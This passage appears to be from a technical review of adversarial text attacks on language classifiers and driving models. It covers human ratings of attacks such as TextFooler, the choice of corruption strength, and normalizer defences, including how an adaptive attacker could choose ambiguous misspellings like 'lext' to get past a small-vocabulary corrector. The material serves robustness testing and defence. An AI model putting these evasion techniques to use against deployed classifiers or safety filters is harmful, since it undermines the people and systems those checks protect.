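| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. People also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for 17 percentage points of this, or 19% of the labels that people would otherwise have got right.

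People did worst at labelling texts altered by BAE and CLARE, choosing the correct label only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks use a language model to propose words that fit a gap in the sentence. "Bad" fits a gap in a film review as well as "good" does, so the altered review can read smoothly but express the opposite opinion. This may be why people suspected these two attacks less often than most of the others. A test of naturalness alone would have ranked them near the top.

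TextFooler shows the reverse pattern. People labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals, with no statistically significant difference, but the texts scored only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping the meaning. Most of them are therefore valid tests for a sentiment classifier, but they would be much less suitable for a system that has to extract facts or follow instructions, where the lost details matter.

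The suspicion figures agree well with those of the earlier study, in which judges suspected 57% of TextFooler's film reviews and 19% of the originals. Unclear meaning seems to be an important cue. In the larger survey, people suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they gave the lowest clarity rating and 25.5% of those they gave the highest.

### Why more changed words did not mean more wrong labels

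Dyrmishi and colleagues also compared texts with different shares of changed words. As the share rose, people became more suspicious of the texts and rated them as less clear and further from the original meaning. But the share had no measurable effect on how often people labeled the texts correctly or on the proportion of altered words they could find.

The labelling result doesn't show that heavier changes are harmless, because the survey included only successful attacks, and an attack normally stops once the classifier fails. Some texts were therefore lightly altered because changing a word or two was enough, perhaps when the attack hit the word the verdict depended on, as with "hardly". Others were heavily altered because the first few changes didn't work. A strength sweep would instead alter the same texts at every strength and show readers the failed attacks too.

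Replacing even one word with a synonym can change a sentence's label. *Double Perturbation* (2021) searches for variants of an original sentence where a single synonym swap changes the model's answer. When people judged the sentiment before and after the swap, their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the sentences the attack found. The search seems more likely to find sentences where the swap also changes people's judgement.

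Asking raters only whether a text is positive or negative also misses most losses of meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) has people rate sentiment from 1 to 5, so a review that goes from glowing to lukewarm counts as changed.

The survey may also have collected too few judgements of lightly altered texts to detect a moderate effect. Of the 1,656 judgements of altered texts in the first part, only 120 were of texts in the lightest band, with up to 5% of words changed, while 452 were of texts in the heaviest. With groups of these sizes, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine percentage points in the share of correct labels.

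The mix of attacks also varied with strength, because FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words. If each attack had the same results at every strength, the averages in the table, weighted by the number of judgements in each band, would give 73% correct labels for texts with up to 20% of words changed and 71% for the rest. The mix therefore hardly affects this comparison. But suspicion would rise from 58% to 62%, so some of the reported increase may come from the attacks themselves rather than the number of changes.

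The result for finding altered words has a simpler explanation. When participants knew the number of changed words, they had to select exactly that many, and they found 52.38% of them on average. Someone picking the same number of words at random would find, on average, 5% of the altered words if 5% of the text had changed, and 40% if 40% had changed. If the proportion found stays level as strength rises, readers' advantage over guessing shrinks.

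All the texts in the survey had at most 50 words. Replacing one word in a 20-word review already changes 5% of the text, so the survey could hardly test small changes, and results may differ for longer documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with academic writing experience looked for research papers altered by BERT-Attack. They identified the altered papers 50% of the time, no better than chance, and picked out the altered passage 8% of the time. The short reviews altered by the same attack raised suspicion 63.9% of the time, three times the rate for originals. Length is one likely reason for the difference, although the tasks also differed. The test with research papers measured only whether people noticed the changes, and a reader who misses an altered word in a long paper may also miss that a claim has changed.

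### The real attack success rate

The ordinary success rate counts every altered text that fools the classifier, including those that changed the meaning. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, propose a corrected figure, the real attack success rate. Five people with native or near-native English score each pair of texts from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree") on whether the two have a similar meaning. The pair passes if the average is at least 2.5. If K is the share of sampled successes that pass, then

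real ASR = ASR × K

On 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, TextFooler fooled the classifier RoBERTa 96.4% of the time. The published real rate is 41.5%, which corresponds to 43 of the 100 sampled pairs passing:

0.964 × 43/100 ≈ 0.415

So about 415 of 964 apparent successes would count. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary rate is nearly as high, at 90.5%, but the real rate is 7.2%, which corresponds to eight pairs out of 100. The real rates differ by 34 points, compared with six for the ordinary rates. According to the paper's summary, people should discard up to 70% of the texts from existing attacks, but its Yelp figures imply 92%.

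K is estimated from a sample, so the real rate is less certain than the ordinary one. With 43 of 100 pairs passing, the 95% margin on K is about ten points either way, which puts the real rate for Rotten Tomatoes between roughly 32% and 51%. Checking 400 pairs would halve the margin.

Whether a pair passes also depends on the cut-off. If three annotators choose "agree" and two choose "disagree", the average is 2.6, which is enough to pass under Herel and colleagues' cut-off. Morris and colleagues use a stricter one, requiring an average of "agree". TextFooler's 3.28 out of 5 is above the midpoint of their scale, so it would have passed a cut-off like Herel and colleagues'.

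An even stricter standard requires every replacement to preserve the meaning. If each replacement has an independent 60% chance of doing so, a text with one replacement passes 60% of the time and a text with five passes only 8% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, combined human ratings of individual replacements with a probabilistic analysis of four attack methods and found that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. This is compatible with people labelling 72% of altered texts correctly, because readers can ignore one odd word when the rest of the review makes the verdict clear.

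### What automatic checks miss

Most attacks check meaning automatically, usually by embedding similarity, which can score opposites as similar. In an example from Herel and colleagues, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "bad" with "tasty" gives 0.89, so no threshold can accept "tasty" and reject "bad".

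They built an alternative encoder by averaging the embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives the same two pairs similarities of 0.63 and 0.95. With this encoder, TextFooler's ordinary success rate on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 96.4% to 89.0%, but its real rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4%, so the ordinary rate ranks the better attack lower. However, the encoder's training data included Yelp reviews and emotion labels, so its advantage may be smaller for opposites that don't express an opinion, such as "left" and "right".

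Because encoders differ so much, the threshold of 0.98 isn't a general standard. Morris and colleagues chose it for one version of BERT. When Herel and colleagues combined TFAdjusted with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the attack succeeded on only 0.3% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

Grammar checkers can miss errors that readers notice. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who compared texts with their originals reported added errors in 40.6%. "Sappy motorbike" breaks no grammatical rule, but a reader may well report it as an error. This also limits what the strict rules of Morris and colleagues can guarantee. LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's texts because the attack had already used LanguageTool to reject every text with one. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution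 Attacks?* (2023) examined four common ways of choosing replacement words and found the usual meaning and grammar checks "highly insufficient" for catching bad replacements.

Another grammar result from the survey is harder to interpret. Readers who saw the altered texts alone apparently reported fewer errors in heavily altered texts and in texts they found suspicious. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the true findings would be the opposite. The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. BERT-Attack's texts had the fewest reported errors when readers saw them alone and the most when readers compared them with the originals, and CLARE's had the opposite result. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is −0.91. The 40.6% figure comes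 from a differently worded question, so this problem wouldn't affect it.

Readability formulas don't measure whether a changed word keeps the meaning. The Flesch score, a common measure of how easy a text is to read, depends only on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. "Left" and "right" both have one syllable, so swapping one for the other in a driving instruction changes the meaning but not the score.

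Some newer tools use a language model to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing. One is *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered inputs for robustness tests. Its judge rated the meaning as unchanged in all texts with formatting changes and in 74% of those with word-level changes. Embedding similarity closely tracked these ratings, but edit distance was almost unrelated to them. The judge and the embeddings could both be right, or they could both miss the same changes, and only a comparison with human ratings can show which is true.

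### Changed names and newer attacks

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), people compared pairs of texts with the changed words highlighted and rated the altered version from 1 (very close to the original) to 5 (very different). TextFooler's versions averaged 2.94 for 603 film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 Trustpilot customer reviews. The Trustpilot classifier predicted whether the writer was male or female, which readers can't reliably check, so comparing the two texts directly is more useful here than measuring label agreement.

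The study examined three kinds of odd replacement: changed names, wrong word forms, and foreign words. In one review, a customer who had imported cables from "the us and china" now imported "yarn from the us and porcelain". Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, and texts containing them had an average rating of 3.12. Together, the three kinds explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so removing them would leave most of the differences between good and bad texts.

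Tonni and colleagues added rules against all three and applied them to the 449 Trustpilot texts with ratings of 4 or 5. New ratings were better for 247 of them, and the average for the whole set improved from 2.82 to 2.54. This probably overstates the benefit, because the new average keeps the old version of any text whose rating did not improve, so it could not have got worse. Most texts also had only one rating, and some of the worst ones would have scored better with a second reader even if unchanged. When three people rated the same Trustpilot pair, all three agreed in only 7% of cases, so a tester should collect several ratings for each text.

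*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, had people rate how suspicious texts seemed on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and used its predictions to generate less suspicious texts. This could reduce the need for human raters, but a text can avoid suspicion even when its meaning has changed, as BAE and CLARE show.

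Attack papers still report automatic scores. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives average similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 for three attacks on news classifiers, about the score the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair "good" and "bad". All three attacks generally replaced names and abbreviations.

The success rates of TextFooler and its contemporaries were measured on classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, from 2018 and 2019, and are a poor guide to current models. The finding that many successful attacks change the meaning still applies, because it concerns the altered texts and their readers, and newer attacks have the same problem. In *LBA* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled film reviews altered by five attacks. Its labels matched the originals for 61% to 66% of the altered reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones.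 Some of the drop may be due to GPT-4o's own errors, since the changes that fooled the first classifier could fool it too.

Human judges were harsher on BeamAttack, which replaces or deletes words to fool classifiers of misinformation. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that judges found 7% of its altered texts kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Of these texts, 96% came from attacks on a version of RoBERTa that had already trained on adversarial examples. A more robust model withstands mild changes, so the attack has to try more drastic ones, and its successes are more likely to have lost the original meaning. If this explains the low score, testers of strong current models need to check successful attacks especially carefully.

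## Choosing and justifying a default level

Human ratings are slow and costly, so few testers collect them at every strength. Most pick one default level, report their main results there, and rely on an automatic limit to keep the text readable. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says researchers use such proxies because checking by hand whether people notice an attack is inefficient and expensive. Testers justify their default levels in several ways, some much better than others.

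### Defaults from earlier papers and software libraries

The easiest way to choose a default level is to copy one from an existing tool. TextAttack, an open-source library for attacking language models and generating extra training data, changes 10% of the words by default when it makes altered copies of a text. Its documentation gives no reason for this figure, and its code example uses 50%.

A good default for training may be too strong for robustness testing. A low default makes sense for training data because light noise mostly preserves the correct label, but a developer can tolerate some wrong labels if the model improves overall. Pluščec and Šnajder report that randomly swapping and deleting words, which can change the correct label, improved models more than replacing or inserting synonyms, which usually doesn't. In a robustness test, if the noise changes a text's correct label, a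 right answer can count as a model failure.

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) presents a library of 117 text transformations contributed by many researchers. The review criteria included following a style guide and supplying test cases, and encouraged novelty and specificity. A contribution can meet all of these criteria and still have a default strength that makes text hard to read.

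The same probability can also cause very different amounts of damage. In the driving instruction "Please continue straight through the next junction before turning left", a 0.1 probability of changing each letter's case alters about six letters, and the sentence stays readable. A 0.25 probability of deleting each word removes two or three of the ten words. If one of them is "left", the driver no longer knows which way to turn.

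Copying a level from earlier work makes results easier to compare if the types of edit, unit of measurement and text lengths also match, but it doesn't show that the original choice was sound.

### A cap on changed words

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, introduce HydraText, an attack designed to fool a model while replacing few words and staying close to the original meaning. They count an attack as failed if it changes more than 25% of the words. They cite three earlier studies, from 2018 to 2020, for this limit but do not explain why it is 25%.

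The texts have between 10 and 100 words, so the 25% cap allows two changed words in the shortest and 25 in the longest. Most attacks stay well below it. When HydraText attacked BERT using the model's confidence scores, it changed between 3.7% and 11.7% of the words on average, depending on the dataset. The cap still affects the success rate, because an attack that needs to change more words than the cap allows counts as a failure.

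A cap on changed words doesn't ensure that the text keeps its meaning. One film review in the study contains the phrase "a solid performance". HydraText changed "solid" to "dependable", while an older attack called PSO changed it to "much". Both attacks replaced one word out of 13, but only the first result makes sense.

Five volunteers labeled film reviews altered by three attacks, HydraText, PSO and GADe, as positive or negative. Their majority label matched the original for 78% of HydraText's reviews, 67% of PSO's and 63% of GADe's. GADe's reviews matched less often than PSO's even though GADe changed slightly fewer words on this dataset (10.6% against 11.2%).

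### Levels set by human judgement

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) used their toolkit, RobTest, to alter texts at five strengths, with many kinds of change, from typos to new sentence structures. For each kind and strength, three annotators judged 50 texts that had fooled the model. A text counted as valid if it kept its original label, preserved the meaning of the part that determines the label, and was not hard to understand. The table gives the share of valid texts for six of the kinds.

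| Kind of change | Unit of strength | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, any number per word | Share of characters | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Typos, at most one per word | Share of words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| Look-alike letters, any number per word | Share of characters | 100% | 98% | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Different word forms, such as "watched" for "watch" | Share of words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
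| Synonyms | Share of words | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Words proposed by a language model | Share of words | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |

These results make it hard to defend a single default for every kind of change. If a tester requires at least 90% of texts to be valid, the highest acceptable level in the table is 0.1 for unrestricted typos, 0.3 for look-alike letters and 0.8 for different word forms. Synonyms fail this standard even at 0.05. Validity also depends on the unit. At a strength of 0.3, 26% of texts with typos are valid when strength is measured in characters, and 100% when it is measured in words with one typo each.

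The valid share for unrestricted typos drops sharply somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The annotators judged no texts between those levels, so a tester who wants to use 0.2 would have to collect new judgements. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because with 50 texts the 95% margin of error on 26% is about 12 percentage points. The annotators also saw the original next to each altered text, which probably made misspelled words easier to recognise.

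Even so, this is better evidence for a level than a copied default, because it directly measures what the limit is meant to protect. It applies only to similar texts, readers and edits. Similarly, the similarity threshold that Morris and colleagues derived from human ratings worked for one sentence encoder but not for others.

### Reporting every level

RobTest also reduces the need for a default by reporting results at seven strengths from 0.05 to 0.6. At each strength, it generates at least 100 altered versions of every input and calculates two scores. The average score is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst-case score is the share of inputs for which the model classifies every version correctly. The table gives both scores, in percent, for the classifier RoBERTa-base on film reviews with random typos.

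| Strength | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 60.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 |

A single default can hide a difference between two models. At a strength of 0.05, RoBERTa-large has a worst-case score of 42.9%, 7.4 points higher than RoBERTa-base. At 0.2, both models score 2.1%, so a study using that default would have found them equally fragile.

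Chen and colleagues also combine the scores into one number that gives more weight to light changes. They order the scores θ₁ to θₙ from the strongest level to the lightest, set V₁ = θ₁, and then repeatedly calculate

V_t = β × V_{t−1} + (1 − β) × θ_t

The last value, Vₙ, is the final score. With the paper's setting of β = 0.5, the score at 0.05 gets half the weight, the score at 0.1 a quarter and the score at 0.2 an eighth. For RoBERTa-base, the published final scores are 82.7 for the average and 21.4 for the worst case.

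This final score depends on which levels the tester includes. Suppose someone added a level of 0.01, where the average score was 94%. The new level would take half the weight and raise the final score from 82.7 to about 88, although the model hadn't changed. The paper recommends a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to put more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but in the formula a smaller β reduces that emphasis. A tester who wants more of it should raise β or, more simply, publish the whole table.

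### Natural typing-error rates

If the input comes from ordinary users, a tester can set the level to match the errors those users make. The test then estimates how often the system would fail in normal use, provided that both the kind of error and its frequency are realistic.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, focus on the kind of error. Their program, MulTypo, puts more typos in longer words, usually towards the end. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard for each language, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It leaves numbers alone because changing them could change the correct answer.

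To check that the typos look human, the researchers compared MulTypo with a simpler program that makes the same four kinds of error but ignores the keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language judged 15 sentences from each program. On average, English readers judged 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages in the results, all except Arabic.

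The models also performed better on MulTypo's more realistic typos than on those from the simpler program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have contained similar typos. A test that uses random letters could therefore overstate how often users' typos cause failures, even if the number of errors is realistic.

Users of MulTypo choose the number of typos per word themselves, as the program doesn't determine a realistic frequency. Zhao and colleagues use 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Their readers saw sentences from all three levels, but the published averages combine the levels and so don't show whether people find 0.7 typos per word as natural as 0.1.

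A tester can instead measure how often typos occur in text that users have sent, after any automatic correction. Suppose one character in every 50 is wrong (an invented figure). The 70-character driving instruction would then contain 1.4 typos on average, or 0.14 per word, which is close to MulTypo's lightest level and well below 0.4.

A level above the average can also be reasonable. If errors were independent, about one instruction in 75 would contain at least five typos, and a carmaker might want to test at 0.5 typos per word to cover such cases. Real errors probably cluster, because some people type badly or in a hurry, so heavily misspelled instructions would be more common than that. The report should state how much of the users' text is at least as corrupted as the chosen level.

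This reasoning gives little support to any particular σ in the driving tests. Teymoorianfard and colleagues call their corruptions realistic partly because a car may receive its instructions through speech recognition. But speech recognition mostly substitutes one correctly spelled word for another, such as "write" for "right", and is unlikely to scramble the letters within words, as their program does.

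### Where the success curve flattens

Another option is to choose the point where attack success stops rising. Teymoorianfard and colleagues chose their query budget of 100 tries partly this way. The method works reasonably well for a budget, because further tries take time but don't make any individual text harder to read.

Greater strength makes text harder to read, so the point where the attack success curve flattens is only an upper limit on the default strength. Raising the strength further adds little attack success, and the text may become unreadable well before that point. In the RobTest results for unrestricted typos, the worst-case score is almost zero at a strength of 0.3, but only 26% of the successful texts are valid. At 0.1, the attack is somewhat less effective, but 94% are valid.

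Flat stretches can also be misleading. In the driving sweep, the failure rate for the object that matters barely changed between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.4, then rose again. Models also level off at different strengths, so this method could give each model its own default and make comparisons harder.

### The case for σ = 0.4

Teymoorianfard and colleagues take their default of σ = 0.4 from prior work. They consider it strong enough to reveal weaknesses but mild enough to keep the instruction readable and its meaning intact.

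Their sweep supports the first part of this claim, since the attack changed the overall reasoning in 83.6% of scenes at this level. The second part lacks comparable evidence because they report no test in which people read the corrupted instructions. They limit the attacker to changes that preserve meaning, but they assume that the program's output meets this limit. The instructions at σ = 0.4 may well be readable, and a small reading test could establish whether they are.

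The first part of the claim has a different weakness. If a tester chooses a level because models fail there, the choice partly explains the high failure rate. The same concern applies to two other settings in the study. The researchers chose a budget of 100 tries partly because it produces substantial attack success, and a one-metre path threshold partly because it still produces measurable success. They also had independent reasons, since 100 tries is manageable and a metre is a meaningful distance on a road. For slowdown, they chose the stricter of the thresholds they considered.

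The attack also works at σ = 0.1, where it changed the overall reasoning in 68.7% of scenes and the path in 24.8%. This is the best reply to the charge of circularity, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues make it themselves. It is good evidence that the failures don't depend on extreme corruption, because the results at σ = 0.1 would still hold even if readers rejected every instruction at σ = 0.4.

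The reply doesn't justify the size of the main result. With σ = 0.1 as the default, it would have been 15 points lower for reasoning and nine points lower for the path. Nobody tested the readability of the most lightly corrupted instructions, and without a clean-text control it is unclear how many of those failures the corruption caused. The sweep also covers only the older of the two driving models. At σ = 0.4, the attack changed the newer model's overall reasoning about half as often as the older model's, and this gap could be larger or smaller at other strengths.

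### Whether changes must go unnoticed

An acceptable level also depends on whether readers are allowed to notice the changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, argues that they should not. People and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so these errors are unlikely to work against a real system. The survey accepts such changes only for making models more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly argue that in systems with human checks, altered text should look natural as well as keep its meaning.

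Yangyi Chen and colleagues take the opposite view in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* (2022), arguing that real attackers need only get their message across. Someone who writes "fr33 del1very" to get an advertisement past a spam filter doesn't care whether customers notice the odd spelling, as long as they understand the offer.

Several of the same researchers later built RobTest, which includes noticeable changes if real users or attackers would plausibly make them. One example is a film review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". Readers will notice the typos and still understand the review. A filter that accepts only fluent text might remove it from the test, even though people send text like this.

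The two sides mostly have different readers in mind. The table shows how the requirements change with the reader.

| Who reads the input | Example | What the text needs | Can the changes be noticeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, before the model acts | An instruction typed into a car | Legibility and the same meaning | Yes |
| The recipient, after an automatic filter | An advertisement sent by email | Legibility and the same meaning | Yes |
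| A person who can reject it | An essay that a teacher reads after a plagiarism check | The same meaning and naturalness | No |
| Software that corrects or rejects it | A form with a spelling checker | The same meaning after the software has processed it | Only if the software lets them through |

In the first case, legibility still matters although nobody sees the text before the car responds, because a person would fail on gibberish too.

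The third case can require a much lower level. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the texts that had fooled a classifier. If reviewers rejected every text they suspected, most of these attacks would fail. The same suspicion would matter far less for an attack on the spam filter.

### A procedure for choosing a level

The following procedure makes it possible to defend a level without relying on how many failures it produces.

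1. **Name the reader.** State who reads the input and whether it has to be legible, keep its meaning or look natural. Then set a minimum, for example that people can recover the full instruction from at least 90% of the texts.
2. **Run a sweep that starts at zero.** Include clean text, with the same query budget as at every other level. Continue until the text is clearly too corrupted, so that the results show where readability begins to fall.
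3. **Test readability on the same texts.** Give people the texts that the model received, including those from failed attacks. For legibility, they shouldn't see the original. For meaning, they need to compare the two.
4. **Fix the level before comparing models.** Choose it on a separate set of inputs. Otherwise, a developer could pick the strength at which a favoured model looks best.
5. **Report the neighbouring levels.** Give the results one step below and one step above the default, together with the measured edit distance. Readers who disagree with the choice can then use another level.

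Teymoorianfard and colleagues partly follow the last step by publishing results for values above and below σ = 0.4. A reading test and a run on clean text would fill the main gaps.

### A worked example with the driving results

The driving results can show how readability would affect the choice. Suppose people read one corrupted instruction from each scene, either the one that changed the model's reasoning or, if none did, the last one the program tried. The next table combines real attack success rates for overall reasoning with invented shares of readable instructions.

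If attack success and readability are independent, multiplying the two rates gives the share of scenes in which the attack succeeds and the text is still readable. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares without this assumption.

| σ | Attack success rate | Readable share (invented) | Product | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.7% | 98% | 0.67 | 0.67–0.69 |
| 0.25 | 77.2% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.72–0.77 |
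| 0.4 | 83.6% | 85% | 0.71 | 0.69–0.84 |
| 0.7 | 86.7% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.37–0.50 |

By this measure, σ = 0.25 scores slightly higher than σ = 0.4 (0.73 versus 0.71), although its attack success rate is lower. The strongest setting ranks first on attack success but last on this measure. The difference between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.4 is too small to settle the choice. With 195 scenes, the success rates alone have margins of error of five or six percentage points, and σ = 0.4 would score higher if 88% of its instructions were readable instead of 85%. Measuring that share to within three points would require judging the readability of about 540 texts.

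The independence assumption is also doubtful. At any given σ, some instructions are lightly corrupted and others badly garbled, by chance. The garbled ones are probably more likely both to change the model's reasoning and to be unreadable. If so, the product overstates the number of readable successes.

For 1,000 scenes at σ = 0.4, with 836 successes and 150 unreadable instructions, the number of readable successes depends on how success and readability are related. If they are independent, about 711 successes are readable. If all 150 unreadable instructions are among the successes, only 686 are readable. If all 150 are among the 164 failures, all 836 successes are readable. The ranges in the table come from this calculation. They rule out σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.7 as the best setting, because even their highest possible values are below the lowest for σ = 0.25. They don't show whether 0.25 or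 0.4 is better.

The tester can avoid the assumption by counting the scenes in which the same instruction both changes the reasoning and is readable. Multiplying the success rate by the readable share is also safe if that share is measured only on successful texts, as in the real attack success rate of Herel and colleagues.

RobTest's measurements allow a rough calculation of this kind. For unrestricted typos, its worst-case scores imply attack success rates of about 63%, 86%, nearly 100% and nearly 100% at strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying these rates by the share of texts that annotators judged valid at each strength gives 60%, 81%, 26% and 6%. By this measure the attack is most effective at 0.1, although its ordinary success rate is higher at 0.3 and 0.5. The calculation assumes that the 50 texts judged at each strength are typical of the successful attacks.

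Even a direct count can miss readable successes if the program stops at the first instruction that breaks the model. That instruction may be unreadable, and a later one might be readable and also work. The search should therefore continue until it finds a readable instruction that works or uses up its budget. The success rate then shows whether any permitted, readable corruption breaks the model. This requires more human judgements, but only for instructions that change the model's reasoning.

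Choosing the level with the most readable successes is useful for finding where an attack does the most harm. But this method still uses the model's failures to set the level, so it is still partly circular, like the case for σ = 0.4. A better default for comparing several models is the highest level that meets the readability minimum. With the invented shares, a minimum of 90% gives σ = 0.25 and a minimum of 80% gives σ = 0.4, regardless of the success rates.

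## What input correction and training do to the trade-off

A default perturbation strength chosen on an unprotected model may not suit a protected one. Many systems clean up their input before it reaches the model, and developers can also train a model on corrupted text. Correction works best on mild corruption because enough of each word survives to identify it, which is largely why people can still read it too. A spelling corrector can therefore undo many of the changes that would pass a legibility test. The attack may then succeed only at strengths where people can no longer read the text.

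### The normalizer for driving instructions

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a corrector of this kind on their driving model. The corrector, a normalizer, applies fixed rules and adds almost no delay. They decided against using a language model to correct the text because it would take too long in a moving car. They also decided against filtering out improbable text, because a filter needs a threshold and discards the instruction instead of repairing it.

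The table shows a corrupted driving instruction at each step. In this example, the vocabulary contains only the ten words of the instruction, and the program picks the word with the smallest edit distance.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Corrupted input | pLeASe cotninue str@ight thruogh the nxet junctoin befroe turnnig lfet |
| Convert to lowercase | please cotninue str@ight thruogh the nxet junctoin befroe turnnig lfet |
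| Remove symbols and fix the spacing | please cotninue stright thruogh the nxet junctoin befroe turnnig lfet |
| Match each word to the vocabulary | please continue straight through the next junction before turning left |
| Restore basic formatting | Please continue straight through the next junction before turning left. |

The same matching would repair most of the heavily corrupted line from the first section, "Pkeqde vomyinye dtrqkgyt yhrkuvh tye mezt kumcyiom vedorw tyrminv lwft". Nine of its ten words are closest to the correct word, and the other, "mezt", is two edits from both "next" and "left". Few people could read this line, so a tester who used only legible text might never reach a strength at which random typos get past the program.

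As mentioned earlier, this normalizer cut the attack success rate for Alpamayo1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. The 95% margin of error on the drop is about nine points, so chance can't explain it. Alpamayo1 with the normalizer did about as well as the newer Alpamayo1.5 without it (42.2%).

Some of the remaining 42.8% may come from words the normalizer restored incorrectly, and some probably comes from the model's own variation between runs. The normalizer may also have changed the format of the instruction. If the researchers compared outputs with the model's output on the original, unprocessed text, any effect of the new format would count as a successful attack. Counting how many corrupted instructions the normalizer restored exactly would help separate these causes. If it restored nearly all of them, most of the 100 tries were repeats of the same input.

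The normalizer's apparent benefit also depends on the query budget. If every try had the same chance of success, the 42.8% success rate with the normalizer would correspond to about 0.6% per try, compared with 1.8% without it. With ten tries, the normalizer would reduce the success rate by two thirds, from 17% to 5%. With 500 tries, it would reduce the rate only from nearly 100% to 94%. These figures are only illustrative, but a tester should use the same budget with and without the defence.

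### The limits of a small vocabulary

A small vocabulary suits driving instructions because they use few words, and most misspellings are closer to the intended word than to any other on the list. An ordinary dictionary contains many more similar words, so the nearest one may be wrong. "Nxet" is one edit from "net" but two from "next", and "lfet" is one edit from "let" but two from "left". A program that chose the nearest dictionary word would output "through the net junction before turning let".

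When a street name or other word is not on the list, the program must either leave it alone, including any typos, or risk turning it into a driving term. Removing symbols can also change "1.5 km" to "15 km" unless the program makes an exception for numbers. Street names and distances may well appear in the separate navigation commands that Alpamayo1.5 accepts. Corrupting only these commands changed the path in 12.4% of scenes, about as often as corrupting the main instruction did (11.5%), so a defence has to cover both inputs.

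Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't address adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs changes to get past it. An attacker who knew the vocabulary could look for words with similar spellings. For example, "lext" is one edit from both "left" and "next", so a program that examines each word separately can't tell which is correct. A person who reads "before turning lext" would have little doubt that it means "left".

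Words that are many edits apart are less likely to be miscorrected. The nearest word to "straight" in the ten-word list is "through", five edits away. After any two edits, "straight" is still at least three edits from "through", so the program will always repair it correctly. A developer can calculate this distance for every word in the vocabulary and avoid commands that are too similar.

### Repairing open text

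Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, built a normalizer for social media posts, which can contain any word. Their program reverses particular tricks, such as replacing ordinary letters with look-alike Unicode characters or inserting invisible characters. If a word has enough punctuation marks inside it and doesn't resemble a web address, the program removes them and rejoins the letters. It leaves typos such as "augmentde texht" unchanged, because corrections that require knowledge of words would have taken too much computing time.

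The researchers tested the normalizer on hate speech classifiers and on models that judge whether one statement supports another. On HateCheck, a test set for hate speech classifiers, invisible characters cut accuracy to less than 15%. The normalizer recovered up to 48.9 percentage points. Among the changes it was meant to reverse, inserted punctuation had the smallest gain, at 6.1 points. On another hate speech test, the normalizer maintained or improved the score on unaltered text.

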